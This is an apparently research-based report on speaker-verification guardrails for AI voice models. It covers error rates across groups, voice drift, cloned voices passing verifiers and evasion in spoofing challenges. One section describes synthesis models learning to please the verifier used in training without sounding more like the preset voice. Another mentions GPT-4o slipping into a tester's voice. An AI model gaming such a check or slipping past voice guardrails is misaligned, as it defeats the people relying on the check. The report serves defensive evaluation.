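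Chouchane and colleagues compared five existing verifiers and found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Fair-Gate's results on the larger lists suggest the trade-off can be avoided.

Women still face more errors than men under Fair-Gate, but it is less clear which kind. Qu and colleagues report false accept rates on VoxCeleb1-H of 3.8% for men and 4.5% for women, and false reject rates of about 1% for both. They probably swapped the two labels, because they set the threshold at a 1% false accept rate. If so, the verifier wrongly rejects women more often than men, and the false accept rates are nearly equal. The GARBE score is the same either way, because it weights the two errors equally.

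A developer could also set a separate threshold for each group. In the example at the start of this section, thresholds of 0.40 for group A and 0.50 for group B would give both groups error rates of 2.3%. Separate thresholds for each language are practical in a preset-voice check, since the developer can find out which language the model is speaking. Separate thresholds for each accent are harder to use in a consent check, because the software would have to detect the uploader's accent, and a mistake would mean applying the wrong threshold.

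### Who bears the errors under each rule?

The group differences above come from tests on human recordings. Their effects on guardrails are inferences, and confirming them would require error rates for each group from a deployed system.

Under a preset-voice rule, the verifier scores the model's voice, so the language and emotion of the reply affect false alarms, but the user's accent and age don't directly affect them. If the enrolment samples are all calm English, the system may more often cut off someone who practises Portuguese with the model or asks it to read a frightening story. OpenAI's footnotes about excessive blocking outside English and discrepancies between languages are consistent with this, but the company has not published enough detail to establish the cause.

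How often this rule misses violations could depend on the user's voice. If the model accidentally imitates a user, the check compares that user's voice with the preset, so users who sound like the preset have the least protection. Reuter and Jessen's scores suggest that an imitation of a Mandarin-speaking woman would pass more easily than one of an English-speaking woman, if the preset is also female and enrolled in the same language as the user's speech.

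A consent-match rule gives less protection to people in groups where different speakers get high similarity scores against each other. With the first verifier that Estevez and Ferrer tested, a consent recording from another man with the same accent would pass about ten times as often for a man with an Indian accent as for an American. The rule also gives less protection to people with many similar voices around them. In Qu and colleagues' tests, ECAPA-TDNN's EER was 1.34% on VoxCeleb1-E, which includes a wider mix of speakers, and 2.62% on VoxCeleb1-H, where the different speakers always share a nationality and sex.

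Someone with dysarthria may have a particularly good reason to clone their own voice. If their speech varies a lot between the consent statement and the sample, the service may refuse them.

Under a blocked-voice rule, high scores have the opposite effect. At a threshold of 0.40, group B in the example has a false reject rate of 0.3%, compared with 2.3% for group A, so the guardrail would more reliably block the voices of group B's protected members. But it would also block ordinary speakers in group B five times as often as those in group A.

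Protected people are more vulnerable when a clone speaks differently from their enrolment samples. A politician enrolled only in Spanish may be poorly protected against a clone that speaks Portuguese, and an actor enrolled from calm interviews may be poorly protected against a clone that shouts. There is less reason to expect a difference by sex. *RVCBench* (2026) reports how similar cloned voices are to the originals. The average scores for women and men were 0.43 for both with the cloning model FishSpeech, 0.51 and 0.50 with Fish Audio S2, and 0.27 and 0.24 with OZSpeech.

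The languages spoken by the people on a protected list will affect whose voices it wrongly blocks. In Reuter and Jessen's tests, pairs of women scored 0.09 on average when one spoke English and the other Mandarin, but 0.39 when both spoke Mandarin. A list of American celebrities would therefore rarely block Mandarin speakers. If the developer added Mandarin-speaking celebrities at the same threshold, many ordinary Mandarin speakers could match them.

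## Does a verifier trained on human speech work on generated speech?

Speaker verifiers are trained on recordings of people, but a guardrail applies them to generated speech. Under a preset-voice rule, generated speech should be easier to verify, because the audio is clean, the developer can enrol and tune on the model's own output, and a company with nine preset voices has to recognise only nine speakers.

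Verification is easy on clean recordings. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tested seven verifiers on good recordings of 42 people reading English sentences, more than half with foreign accents. When the verifiers had to tell each speaker from the others, four had an average EER of 0% and the worst had 5%. A model that speaks calmly in a preset voice should produce audio of about this quality.

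### How much do generated voices drift?

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, tested whether their dialogue model, also called Moshi, kept its own voice or picked up the user's. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. A verifier built on WavLM, a self-supervised speech network, then compared each later segment of Moshi's speech with both speakers' first segments. It was closer to Moshi's first segment in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). The share of correct matches stayed between 98.4% and 99.3% for segments that began 20 to 45 seconds into the conversation, so the team concluded that the voice did not drift. They attributed this to training Moshi with one consistent voice, which is also how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep to its preset voices.

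The verifier in this test only had to pick the closer of two references, so the test needed no threshold. The test is good for detecting imitation of the user but poor for detecting drift in general. If Moshi had drifted into a third person's voice, the segment would still have counted as correct as long as that voice sounded more like Moshi than like the user. It's also unclear how many of the 133 exceptions were real imitations and how many were the verifier's mistakes.

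Drift does appear in longer conversations. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Moshi and three newer models, all of which can listen and speak at the same time. Each model held 90 simulated English conversations with a target length of ten minutes. A language model wrote the user's replies based on what the voice model had said, and a speech synthesiser read them out. The researchers then used ECAPA-TDNN to compare chunks of two to three seconds from each later minute of the voice model's speech with its first minute. The table gives the average similarity scores.

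| Model | Minutes 1–2 | Minutes 4–5 | Last measured minute | Conversations in that minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 11 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 49 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 12 |

The lowest scores coincide with a breakdown of speech. In the last minute, transcripts of the audio from PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat had almost nothing in common with the text they were supposed to be speaking. A user would notice that, and software that monitors speech quality could stop it without checking the speaker's voice. But PersonaPlex's voice had changed well before its speech broke down. Between the sixth and seventh minutes, its similarity score had fallen to 0.44, while the mismatch between text and speech was still only 17.6% of words.

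A guardrail's threshold determines whether it would have stopped these voices. The average PersonaPlex score would have passed a threshold of 0.25 even in the last minute. The average Moshi score would have failed a threshold of 0.60 after seven minutes, although Moshi was still speaking its text almost perfectly.

Kim and colleagues measured how far each model's voice moved from its first minute, so their scores can't show whether it moved towards the user's voice or towards some other voice. A model that used the wrong voice throughout would have scored well.

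The measurement method may also cause some of the drift. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) reports similarity scores for successive two-second chunks of long utterances. The scores fell as the utterance went on for every synthesis system and also for the genuine recordings. Drift in a generated voice therefore means little without a human voice for comparison, which the ten-minute conversations lacked. Still, MiniCPM-o 4.5 lost only 0.04 when measured the same way as PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat, so the method can hardly explain their losses of 0.45 and 0.58. Moshi's loss of 0.12 is harder to interpret.

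Developers can also reduce drift in the model itself. Kim and colleagues trained three of the models to behave late in a conversation as they do in short ones, and changed how the models store older parts of the conversation. In minutes 8 to 10, the similarity score rose from 0.34 to 0.62 for PersonaPlex and from 0.52 to 0.80 for Raon-SpeechChat. Without the storage change, both scores fell to about 0.15 by the end of a 20-minute conversation, twice the length used in training, so a ten-minute test doesn't show that a voice will stay stable for twenty minutes.

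### Can a fixed threshold catch a changed voice?

Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SpeakerSleuth* on 606 dialogues from television, meetings, studio recordings and synthetic speech, each with five turns by a target speaker. In one version, all five turns were in the speaker's own voice. In two others, voice conversion software changed one turn to the voice of someone of the opposite sex or of a similar-sounding person. Verifiers compared every turn with a separate reference clip and flagged the dialogue if any turn scored below 0.4.

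| Result | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged dialogues that passed | 8.5% | 79.3% |
| Changes to the opposite sex that it caught | 95.5% | 32.2% |
| Changes to a similar voice that it caught | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| Correct choice of the best match among three clips | 91.0% | 82.8% |

ECAPA-TDNN seems to catch nearly every changed voice, but it also flagged 91.5% of the dialogues in which nothing had changed, so its alarms are almost no evidence that a voice changed. The false-alarm rate is high partly because a dialogue passes only if all five turns pass. If the turns were independent, a pass rate of 61% per turn would give whole dialogues a pass rate of only 8.5%. At the same threshold, the WavLM verifier missed two-thirds of the changes, even those from a man's voice to a woman's.

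Both verifiers did much better in the last row, where the task was to choose the clip that best matched the speaker, without a threshold. Their scores evidently contained useful information that the 0.4 threshold discarded. The results are probably worse than a developer would get on a model's own output, because television and meeting recordings contain noise and both verifiers used the same threshold.

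Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with voices that change within a single utterance in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*. They built 128 artificial clips, half of which changed speaker, either abruptly or through a gradual cross-fade. A fixed threshold of 0.90 on the similarity between neighbouring segments gave an F1 score of 0.62, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is the best score. Flagging every clip would have given 0.67. The embeddings came from a general speech network rather than a speaker verifier, which probably lowered the score. GPT-4o reached 0.91 when it judged the same similarity scores, but the paper lists a threshold of 0.96 for it, so much of the improvement may come from a better threshold.

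The choice of reference matters as well as the threshold. *SceneTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for drama dubbing, does not rely on a single reference clip, because one clip may not represent every way a character speaks. Its software computes an embedding for each of the character's utterances, finds the largest cluster and scores every utterance against the cluster's centre. This detects drift but would not enforce a preset-voice rule, because if a model used the wrong voice for most of a performance, that voice would form the largest cluster and become the reference. A developer can avoid this problem by building the cluster beforehand from approved audio.

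### What do speaker embeddings measure?

People recognise a voice partly by its pitch range and timbre, which anatomy determines, and partly by habits such as rhythm, phrasing and accent. Carbonneau and colleagues tested how much of this information is in the embeddings of seven common verifiers. They measured eleven features of each recording, such as average pitch and speaking rate, and used linear regression to try to predict each feature from the embedding alone. If the regression can predict a feature, the embedding contains information about it.

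The embeddings contained much about average pitch, the balance of high and low frequencies, and other aspects of voice quality, but little about speaking rate, the length of vowel-like sounds, or how much a speaker's pitch and loudness vary. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this to the training task. A verifier has to learn only enough to separate speakers, and if pitch range and timbre are sufficient for that, it doesn't need to learn rhythm. The older x-vectors contained more of the dynamic features than newer embeddings that verify speakers better, so a lower error rate doesn't imply a fuller description of the voice.

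The regressions also recovered the length of the audio file, which has nothing to do with who is speaking. To see whether such irrelevant factors affect similarity scores, Carbonneau and colleagues split one person's recordings at random into two groups, treated one as genuine and the other as synthetic, and calculated the EER. A verifier that responds only to identity should have an EER of 50%, or chance level, because no threshold should be able to separate the two groups. In this test, a lower EER is worse because it means that the scores reflect some difference other than the speaker.

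All seven verifiers had an EER of 50% or 51% when the groups were random. The team then made the groups differ in length, noise or equalisation (the balance between high and low frequencies). The table shows results for three of the verifiers. GE2E is an older verifier.

| Difference between the two groups | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM Large with ECAPA-TDNN | GE2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random groups) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
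| Short and long recordings | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Faint white noise (40 decibels) | 47% | 48% | 42% |
| Moderate white noise (20 decibels) | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Noise as strong as the speech (0 decibels) | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Weaker low frequencies | 47% | 43% | 7% |
| Weaker high frequencies | 38% | 32% | 1% |
| Weaker high frequencies, then corrected | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Sorting recordings by length lowered the EER to between 30% and 39% across the seven verifiers. The equalisation filters did not change the speaker's identity to human listeners, but they lowered the EER for most verifiers, and almost to zero for GE2E. The correction in the last row, a filter that gives the altered recordings the same average spectrum as the originals, brought the EER back to between 44% and 50%.

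These figures measure how well the scores separate untouched recordings from equalised ones, not how often a guardrail would reject the right speaker. Suppose that untouched recordings of a person score between 0.80 and 0.90 and equalised ones between 0.65 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.78 would separate the two groups perfectly, so the EER would be 0%, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.50 would accept every recording. The experiment shows that sound quality changes the scores, but whether that causes errors depends on how close the scores are to the guardrail's threshold.

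A preset-voice check is most likely to run into trouble when the product is updated. A new version of the model may sound brighter or have less background hiss, which could lower its scores against the old enrolment samples even though the voice is the same. A studio recording of the original actor could be a poor reference for the same reason. Enrolling audio from the version in use avoids both problems.

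Because the verifier lacks information about rhythm, it also makes the opposite error, missing a change. If a model kept its pitch and timbre but took on the user's pace, pauses and phrasing, the similarity score might hardly change. Many developers would not call that a change of voice, but the user might still feel that the model was mimicking them.

Carbonneau and colleagues offer a separate measure of rhythm for such cases. Their software sorts short stretches of speech into groups that roughly correspond to types of sound, such as vowels and silences, and records how long the stretches in each group last. It then compares two sets of durations by measuring how far one would have to shift to match the other. The average distance was 2.2 between two halves of one person's recordings and 18.4 between people who spoke at nearly the same speed. The method needs enough speech to estimate a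 distribution of durations, so it would probably suit a review of complete conversations better than a live check.

### Why is a natural-sounding model hard to police?

A better speech generator leaves fewer clues when it fails. When PersonaPlex's speech broke down, the garbled words made the failure obvious. But when GPT-4o slipped into a tester's voice, it kept speaking fluently, and anyone who started listening at that moment would have heard nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues note that a turn can sound natural in isolation and still clash with the rest of the dialogue. A drifted voice is a plausible human voice, so detecting the mistake requires comparing it with the voice the model was supposed to use.

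A spoofing detector can't fill this gap, because the approved voice is synthetic too. Such detectors are also becoming less reliable on speech from new generators. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) ran a widely available detector on clones of meeting speech made with Qwen3-TTS, a recent synthesis model. In one of the model's two cloning modes, the detector flagged 1% of the clones and 17% of the genuine recordings as synthetic.

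As models become more expressive, the check also has to accept a wider range of speech. One preset voice may have to whisper, laugh, speak Spanish and play a pirate. The emotion results in the previous section suggest that each of these will lower the score against a calm enrolment sample.

As an invented example, suppose that a preset voice scores 0.70 on average in ordinary speech and 0.50 when it plays characters, and that a similar-sounding stranger averages 0.35. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08.

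| Threshold | Ordinary speech rejected | Character speech rejected | Stranger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| 0.31 | almost none | 1% | 69% |

The guardrail interrupts more than half of the character speech at the higher threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it accept the stranger two-thirds of the time, even though the stranger sounds no more like the preset than before.

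Enrolling character speech separately would help. If it scored 0.70 on average against its own reference, the developer could keep the threshold at 0.51 and accept any audio that matched either reference. The stranger would have two chances to pass, but would still get through less than 5% of the time. The gain shrinks as the number of styles grows, because every new reference is another voice that a stranger might resemble. The developer also can't enrol every style if the model can perform any character on request.

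Designing a model only for conversation, as with GPT-Live, can limit the problem because the verifier has a narrower range of speech to accept. The developer of an audiobook narrator can't restrict the model this way.

### Do synthesis models learn to please the verifier?

Speech synthesis researchers also use verifiers when they develop cloning systems. They commonly report the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated speech and of the original speaker, and treat a higher score as progress. Verifier embeddings can also be given to a synthesis model to specify which voice to produce. Carbonneau and colleagues write that developers can use these embeddings to align models too, and cite Koel-TTS, which learned from preferences between alternative outputs.

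This creates a risk for a guardrail, because a model can raise its score without sounding more like the preset voice. Suppose a model generates several versions of each sentence and training favours the one with the highest similarity score. Each score combines true resemblance with the verifier's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of the apparent gain from picking the highest score is error. Over many such choices, the model could learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates. If the developer then used that verifier as a guardrail, the verifier would give high scores to speech that listeners no longer recognised as the preset voice.

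*Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, describes models trained with a reward for accurate transcription. The models tended to speak in a monotone, which is easy for software to transcribe but unpleasant to listen to. Transcription accuracy is only an analogy for voice similarity, but the result suggests that a verifier used to train a model is a poor judge of that model.

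A developer can check whether a model is fitting the errors of the verifier used in training by scoring its output with a second verifier that had no part in training. If the first verifier's scores rise during training and the second's don't, the model is probably fitting the first verifier's errors, and the guardrail should use the second. This protection is incomplete because verifiers share some weaknesses. All seven that Carbonneau and colleagues examined largely missed rhythm, so a model could get the rhythm of a voice wrong and still score well on all seven.

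### Do verifiers agree with listeners?

Similarity scores follow human judgement to some extent. Carbonneau and colleagues cite earlier work in which distances between embeddings correlated with listeners' ratings of cloned voices. Yang and colleagues agree that the scores are useful, but note that verifiers learn to sort recordings by speaker rather than to measure how alike two voices sound, and that raising an already high score makes little audible difference. A score is therefore more trustworthy for distinguishing a man's voice from a woman's than for detecting a slight change in a preset.

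The Qwen3-TTS study appears to go further and find that similarity and human judgement conflict. Baroudi and colleagues played listeners a real meeting recording and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. They also scored each system out of 100 on speaker similarity, combining a verifier's cosine similarity with a comparison of non-verbal sounds such as breaths.

| System | Clones that listeners took for the real recording | Speaker score |
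|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, using only a speaker embedding | 35.6% | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-TTS, using a recording and its transcript | 27.0% | 52.2 |
| Chatterbox | 9.0% | 24.4 |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% | 59.4 |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 64.7 |

F5-TTS had the highest speaker score but fooled listeners least. Across the five systems, the rank correlation between speaker score and success at fooling listeners was −0.70. With so few systems, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 23% of the time. The team also had only three listeners, all from the same workplace.

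The listeners also judged realism, not identity. They reported missing background sounds, an unnaturally steady pace and, in some cases, no breathing. F5-TTS may well have reproduced the speaker's timbre better than the other systems while sounding obviously artificial. The study is therefore weak evidence against using verifiers to judge identity, but it does show that a clone can get a high similarity score without being convincing. A guardrail that ranked clones by similarity alone might rate the least believable one as the most dangerous.

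Listeners can provide the standard that a verifier lacks for deciding whether generated speech sounds like the same person. In another part of the *SpeakerSleuth* study, three people ranked a genuine clip and three clones by how closely they resembled a reference speaker. On the 50 sets that all three ranked, their agreement was 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. If people agree this well about a developer's own preset voices, the developer could have them judge a few hundred outputs with borderline scores and set the threshold at the score where they start to hear a different speaker.

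## How do the checks fare against cloned voices and deliberate evasion?

Cloning systems aim to reproduce a particular person's voice, so their output should score high against that person's recordings. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a verifier mistakes such clones for the real person. They cloned the voices of 25 men and 25 women from a collection of Mandarin speech, using 20 minutes of each person's recordings and three open-source systems. They set the verifier's threshold so that it should accept only 0.01% of other people's voices.

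The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones from a voice conversion system, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. It accepted 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from two text-to-speech systems. The average similarity scores were 0.56, 0.60 and 0.68. Two genuine recordings of the same person typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that clones can easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems. But the only verifier they describe is an ECAPA-TDNN network that they trained themselves on VoxCeleb, so the results don't measure any company's product. They also don't report how often it rejected genuine speakers. The 0.01% figure may be imprecise, because they may have set the threshold on the ten speakers reserved for development, who form only 45 different pairs.

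### What the acceptance rates mean under each rule

Whether an accepted clone is a failure depends on what the guardrail is enforcing. The table applies the three acceptance rates to each rule.

| Rule | What the verifier compares | Implication at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Consent-match | a cloned consent statement with a genuine sample of the person | 43% to 83% of the fake statements pass |
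| Blocked-voice | generated speech with genuine recordings of a protected person | 17% to 57% of the clones get out |
| Preset-voice | the model's speech with the actor's own recordings | 17% to 57% of the permitted clips fail |

The last row applies only if the developer enrols the human actor. Enrolling the model's own output should avoid most of these false alarms.

A protected list needs a looser threshold. Hong and colleagues didn't test one, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If each system's clone scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, a threshold of 0.58 gives acceptance rates of about 43%, 56% and 80%, close to the measured ones. To estimate false matches, suppose that scores for pairs of different people also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0.10 and 0.01% of scores above 0.58.

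| Threshold | Clones caught, worst to best of the three systems | False matches per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 43% to 80% | 0.01% |
| 0.45 | 82% to 97% | 0.3% |
| 0.36 | 95% to 99.6% | 2.2% |

Catching at least 95% of every system's clones would therefore multiply false matches by about 220. If the list had 100 people and the comparisons were independent, the guardrail would block about 89% of harmless voices. False matches would be even more common in a group whose voices score closer together. If scores between different people averaged 0.30 instead of 0.10, with the same 0.01% above 0.58, about 21% of comparisons would be false matches at the loosest threshold.

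### Why did another study separate clones so well?

Gerstner found that an unmodified verifier, TitaNet, could tell real recordings of a person from clones, even though it was trained only on human speech. It compared each clip with real recordings of the person and treated a low score as a sign of cloning. Gerstner measured the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real clip scores higher than a randomly chosen clone. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

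The AUC was 0.91 on real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from the internet, and 0.98 on clones of 46 people who had taken part in recorded video calls.

These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because AUC measures how well scores rank clips and does not depend on a threshold. Suppose the scores of real clips and clones follow bell curves of the same width, and a service sets its threshold to accept 95% of real clips.

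| AUC | Clones accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | 69% |
| 0.91 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 10% |

The first row corresponds to the AUC Gerstner cites for ECAPA-TDNN on the celebrity clips. An acceptance rate of 69% is within the range Hong and colleagues measured for the same type of network.

The generators and the enrolment differed too. All the video-call clones came from one voice conversion method published in 2023, whereas Hong and colleagues used three systems and gave each 20 minutes of the target's speech. Gerstner averaged about two minutes of enrolment audio per person in the video-call test. He also averaged the AUC over the 46 people. The averaged AUC measures how well the scores separate within each person, so it hides any differences between people that would make one shared threshold work badly.

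Differences in sound quality may also explain some of the separation. Carbonneau and colleagues found that changes in equalisation alone could shift a verifier's scores, and cloning can change a recording's sound quality as well as the voice.

A high AUC in this test is bad for a protected list. It means clones score lower than the protected person's real recordings, so a threshold that catches nearly all the real recordings will miss many clones. Developers should therefore set the threshold using clones of consenting people.

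### Can a match show that someone authorised the speech?

Voice conversion involves a target, whose voice the listener hears, and a driver, who supplies the words and manner of speaking. Gerstner tested whether TitaNet could recognise the driver. If it could, a service could let people use a synthetic version of their own voice while stopping anyone else from using it.

Gerstner had each of the 46 people drive a clone of their own voice and clones of the other 45. TitaNet's embeddings followed the sound of the voice rather than the person driving it. When the enrolment samples came from people driving clones of their own voices, TitaNet accepted speech in the enrolled person's voice even if somebody else was driving it, and rejected speech that the enrolled person was driving in another voice.

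A voice match can't show that the person authorised the speech. If an actor licenses their voice for audiobooks and someone uses the same clone for a fraudulent call, both outputs should match the actor. The service would have to establish permission another way, such as by checking which account made the request.

Gerstner then retrained TitaNet to group clips by driver, using clips from 40 of the people, and tested it on the other six. The results improved, but six people are too few to show how reliable the method would be. The method also can't help with text-to-speech, where the user supplies only words and there is no driver to identify.

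### A test of a blocked-voice filter

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a blocked-voice rule on a working speech generator. Its filter checks the sample a user supplies for cloning, not the generated speech. If the sample scores above 0.86 against any recording of a blocked speaker, the software replaces it with a permitted speaker's sample. That threshold was the default for its WavLM-based verifier.

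The team compared this filter with an ideal one that always identifies the speaker correctly. The AUC here is the probability that the output for a permitted speaker resembles the requested voice more closely than the output for a blocked speaker does.

| Blocked speakers | AUC with the verifier | AUC with perfect identification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

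Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that the filter gives little protection at its default threshold. Their detailed figures suggest that it failed by blocking almost everyone. With one blocked speaker, the average similarity between the output and the requested voice fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for that speaker, the same drop as with perfect identification. But similarity also fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for permitted speakers, whose voices the filter should not have blocked.

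The 15-speaker test with perfect identification also supports this reading. The software gave every blocked speaker's request a permitted voice, but the outputs still had an average similarity of 0.91 to the closest of the other 14 blocked speakers, well above the threshold. A threshold chosen for this verifier and these recordings might have worked much better, but the team didn't test one.

They also tried changing the generator so that it could no longer produce the blocked voices. The best AUC was 0.95 for one speaker, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. The version that did best with one speaker also made the speech less intelligible when someone requested the blocked voice. A speech recogniser got 7.9% of the words wrong, compared with 2.7% before the change. The advantage of changing the generator is that people who download the model and run it themselves still get the protection, whereas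 they could remove an external filter.

### Screening consent recordings

A spoofing detector can help screen consent recordings. These are supposed to come from living people, so a service has a reason to reject any recording the detector correctly identifies as synthetic. The detector can't screen a voice model's output this way, because all of that output is synthetic.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) identifies two fundamental difficulties with these detectors. They may not recognise speech from a new kind of generator, and all of them label some genuine speech as fake.

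Hong and colleagues' detector did much worse when tested on new generators. Its EER was 0.83% on speech from the three systems that produced its training data, but 24.84% on a set of 326 clips, 169 of them synthetic and from eight other systems. With so few clips, the second figure is uncertain by about six or seven percentage points either way. The new clips also came mainly from demonstrations and closed products, so differences in recording may explain some of the increase. A change of language probably explains little of it, since the detector had EERs of only 3.5% and 4.6% on two older English test sets.

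The increase would greatly weaken a consent check that uses both a verifier and a detector. If 82.7% of clones pass the verifier and the two systems make independent errors, 0.7% of clones would pass both checks at the detector's lower EER and about 21% at the higher one. At the higher EER, the detector would also reject a quarter of genuine consent recordings.

Larger tests show the same weakness. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for spoofing detectors and for verifiers that must resist clones. The fifth used recordings of almost 2,000 people, and 53 teams took part. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, looked at the detectors that were allowed to use outside training data and invited the makers of the best five to test them on other collections of recordings. Four accepted, and their detectors had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on the challenge's own data. On five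 other collections, the EERs were between 10% and 27%, except for one of 6.9%.

Adding older training data barely helped. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of past challenge data and tested it on 14 collections. Its average EER was 11.7% whether it was trained on only the newest data or on all three challenge sets.

A detector that ranked clips well could still classify them badly. At the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand, the detector with the lowest weighted error at its own best threshold did no better than accepting or rejecting every clip. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the fixed threshold was designed for log-likelihood ratios. Converting the scores with a simple formula removed most of the problem.

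A consent recording could also mix genuine and synthetic speech. In *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a collection that includes such recordings, and existing detectors did badly on them. Training on the collection raised accuracy above 97%, but some errors remained on complex mixtures. The test also had only 12 speakers, so it's unclear how well the improvement would carry over to a large service.

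### Combining the two checks

Spoofing-aware speaker verification is meant to accept a recording only if it is human speech from the right person. It therefore suits a consent check but not a guardrail on generated speech, which it should reject regardless of whose voice it resembles.

ASVspoof 5 scored these systems by a weighted cost:

$$\text{cost}=1.58\,P_{FR}+0.16\,P_{FA,\text{human}}+0.84\,P_{FA,\text{clone}}$$

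Here $P_{FR}$ is the share of genuine speakers that the system rejects, and the other two terms are the shares of human impostors and clones that it accepts. A system that accepts every recording has a cost of 1. The best entry had a cost of 0.28 when teams could use only specified training data and 0.07 when they could use outside data and large pretrained models. If all three error rates were equal, they would be about 11% in the first case and 3% in the second.

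Among the entries that used outside data, the winner combined one verifier with 12 detectors. This much computation is practical for a consent check because the check runs once for each voice.

The WildSpoof challenge tested the same task on less controlled recordings. Some teams built speech generators, and others built verifiers to resist cloned speech (Wu, Jung and colleagues, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*, 2025). Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues entered a system that combined a detector with three verifiers (*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, 2026). The detector's EER was 0.16% on data like its training data, but the combined system had an average cost of 0.20. The team attributes the difficulty to unfamiliar datasets, including ASVspoof 5.

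*Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) found that general models that accept audio and follow written instructions performed close to chance when given only a prompt. Training them for the task made them competitive with conventional specialised systems.

### What happens when someone tries to evade the check?

In Hong and colleagues' study, 43% to 83% of the clones passed without being aimed at a particular verifier, so their makers needed no knowledge of it. Baali and colleagues found that noise and echo can also raise errors without anyone knowing how the verifier works.

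In seven of the 16 types of attack in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation, contributors had altered the cloned speech to mislead the detector, the verifier or both. Among the better half of the systems limited to specified training data, alterations aimed at the verifier raised the median cost by more than 0.1. Systems with outside data did much better against every type of attack, and the gap between altered and ordinary clones was smaller.

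Contributors of these attacks could test their clones on stand-in systems but not on the competing entries, according to an earlier summary also called *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). The stand-in verifier and the one the organisers used to measure the threat both used ECAPA-TDNN. The organisers' verifier had an EER of 5% at telling real people apart and much higher EERs against the clones. Some of that increase may come from the shared design, so a company with a different, undisclosed verifier might do better.

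Robustness against one attack doesn't imply robustness against another. Detectors limited to specified training data were worst at detecting speech from an old method that joins recorded fragments, and best at detecting clones from two modern systems. For detectors that could use outside data and pretrained models, speech from the old method was among the easiest to detect.

Few of these results come from a guardrail on a deployed generator. Participants in the challenges received finished recordings, and anyone preparing such recordings can alter the sound directly. When a company runs both the generator and the verifier on its own servers, users can influence the audio that reaches the verifier only through what they type, say or upload, so the challenge results probably overstate the risk from altered audio. The results apply more directly to a consent check, where users control the recordings.

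The challenge results also cover only false accepts, which would defeat a consent check. To get past a protected list, a user needs the verifier to falsely reject a voice that listeners still recognise. Research on voice anonymisation has a related aim, but King explains that it tries to hide the speaker from listeners as well as from verifiers. Its success therefore doesn't show that a voice can stay recognisable to people while its verification score falls. The studies above don't show how often a determined user could achieve this with a hosted model.

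A company can make repeated attempts harder by withholding the similarity score, limiting new voices per account and reviewing accounts that trigger many blocks. These measures reduce what a user can learn from each failure, but they don't improve the verifier. They offer no protection once people can run the generator themselves.

### Can a developer put a limit on the errors?

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, propose a method called PV-VASM, which estimates an upper limit on how often a spoofing detector will fail against a given generator. The developer generates many clips and records the probability $Z$ that the detector assigns to each one being human. The detector makes a mistake when $Z$ is above one half. The method uses a standard inequality that holds for any positive number $t$:

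$$P(Z>\tfrac12)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t(Z-1/2)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over all the speech the generator could produce, so the developer has to estimate it. PV-VASM divides the clips into batches, takes the largest batch average and adds a safety margin. It then uses the $t$ that gives the lowest limit and calculates the probability that this limit is too low.

For six text-to-speech systems, the limits ranged from 14% to 52%. After Kushnir and colleagues trained the detector further on a tenth of the clips from each system, the limits on the remaining clips fell to between 6% and 27%. Retraining on speech from a new generator is therefore a useful defence if the developer can obtain that speech.

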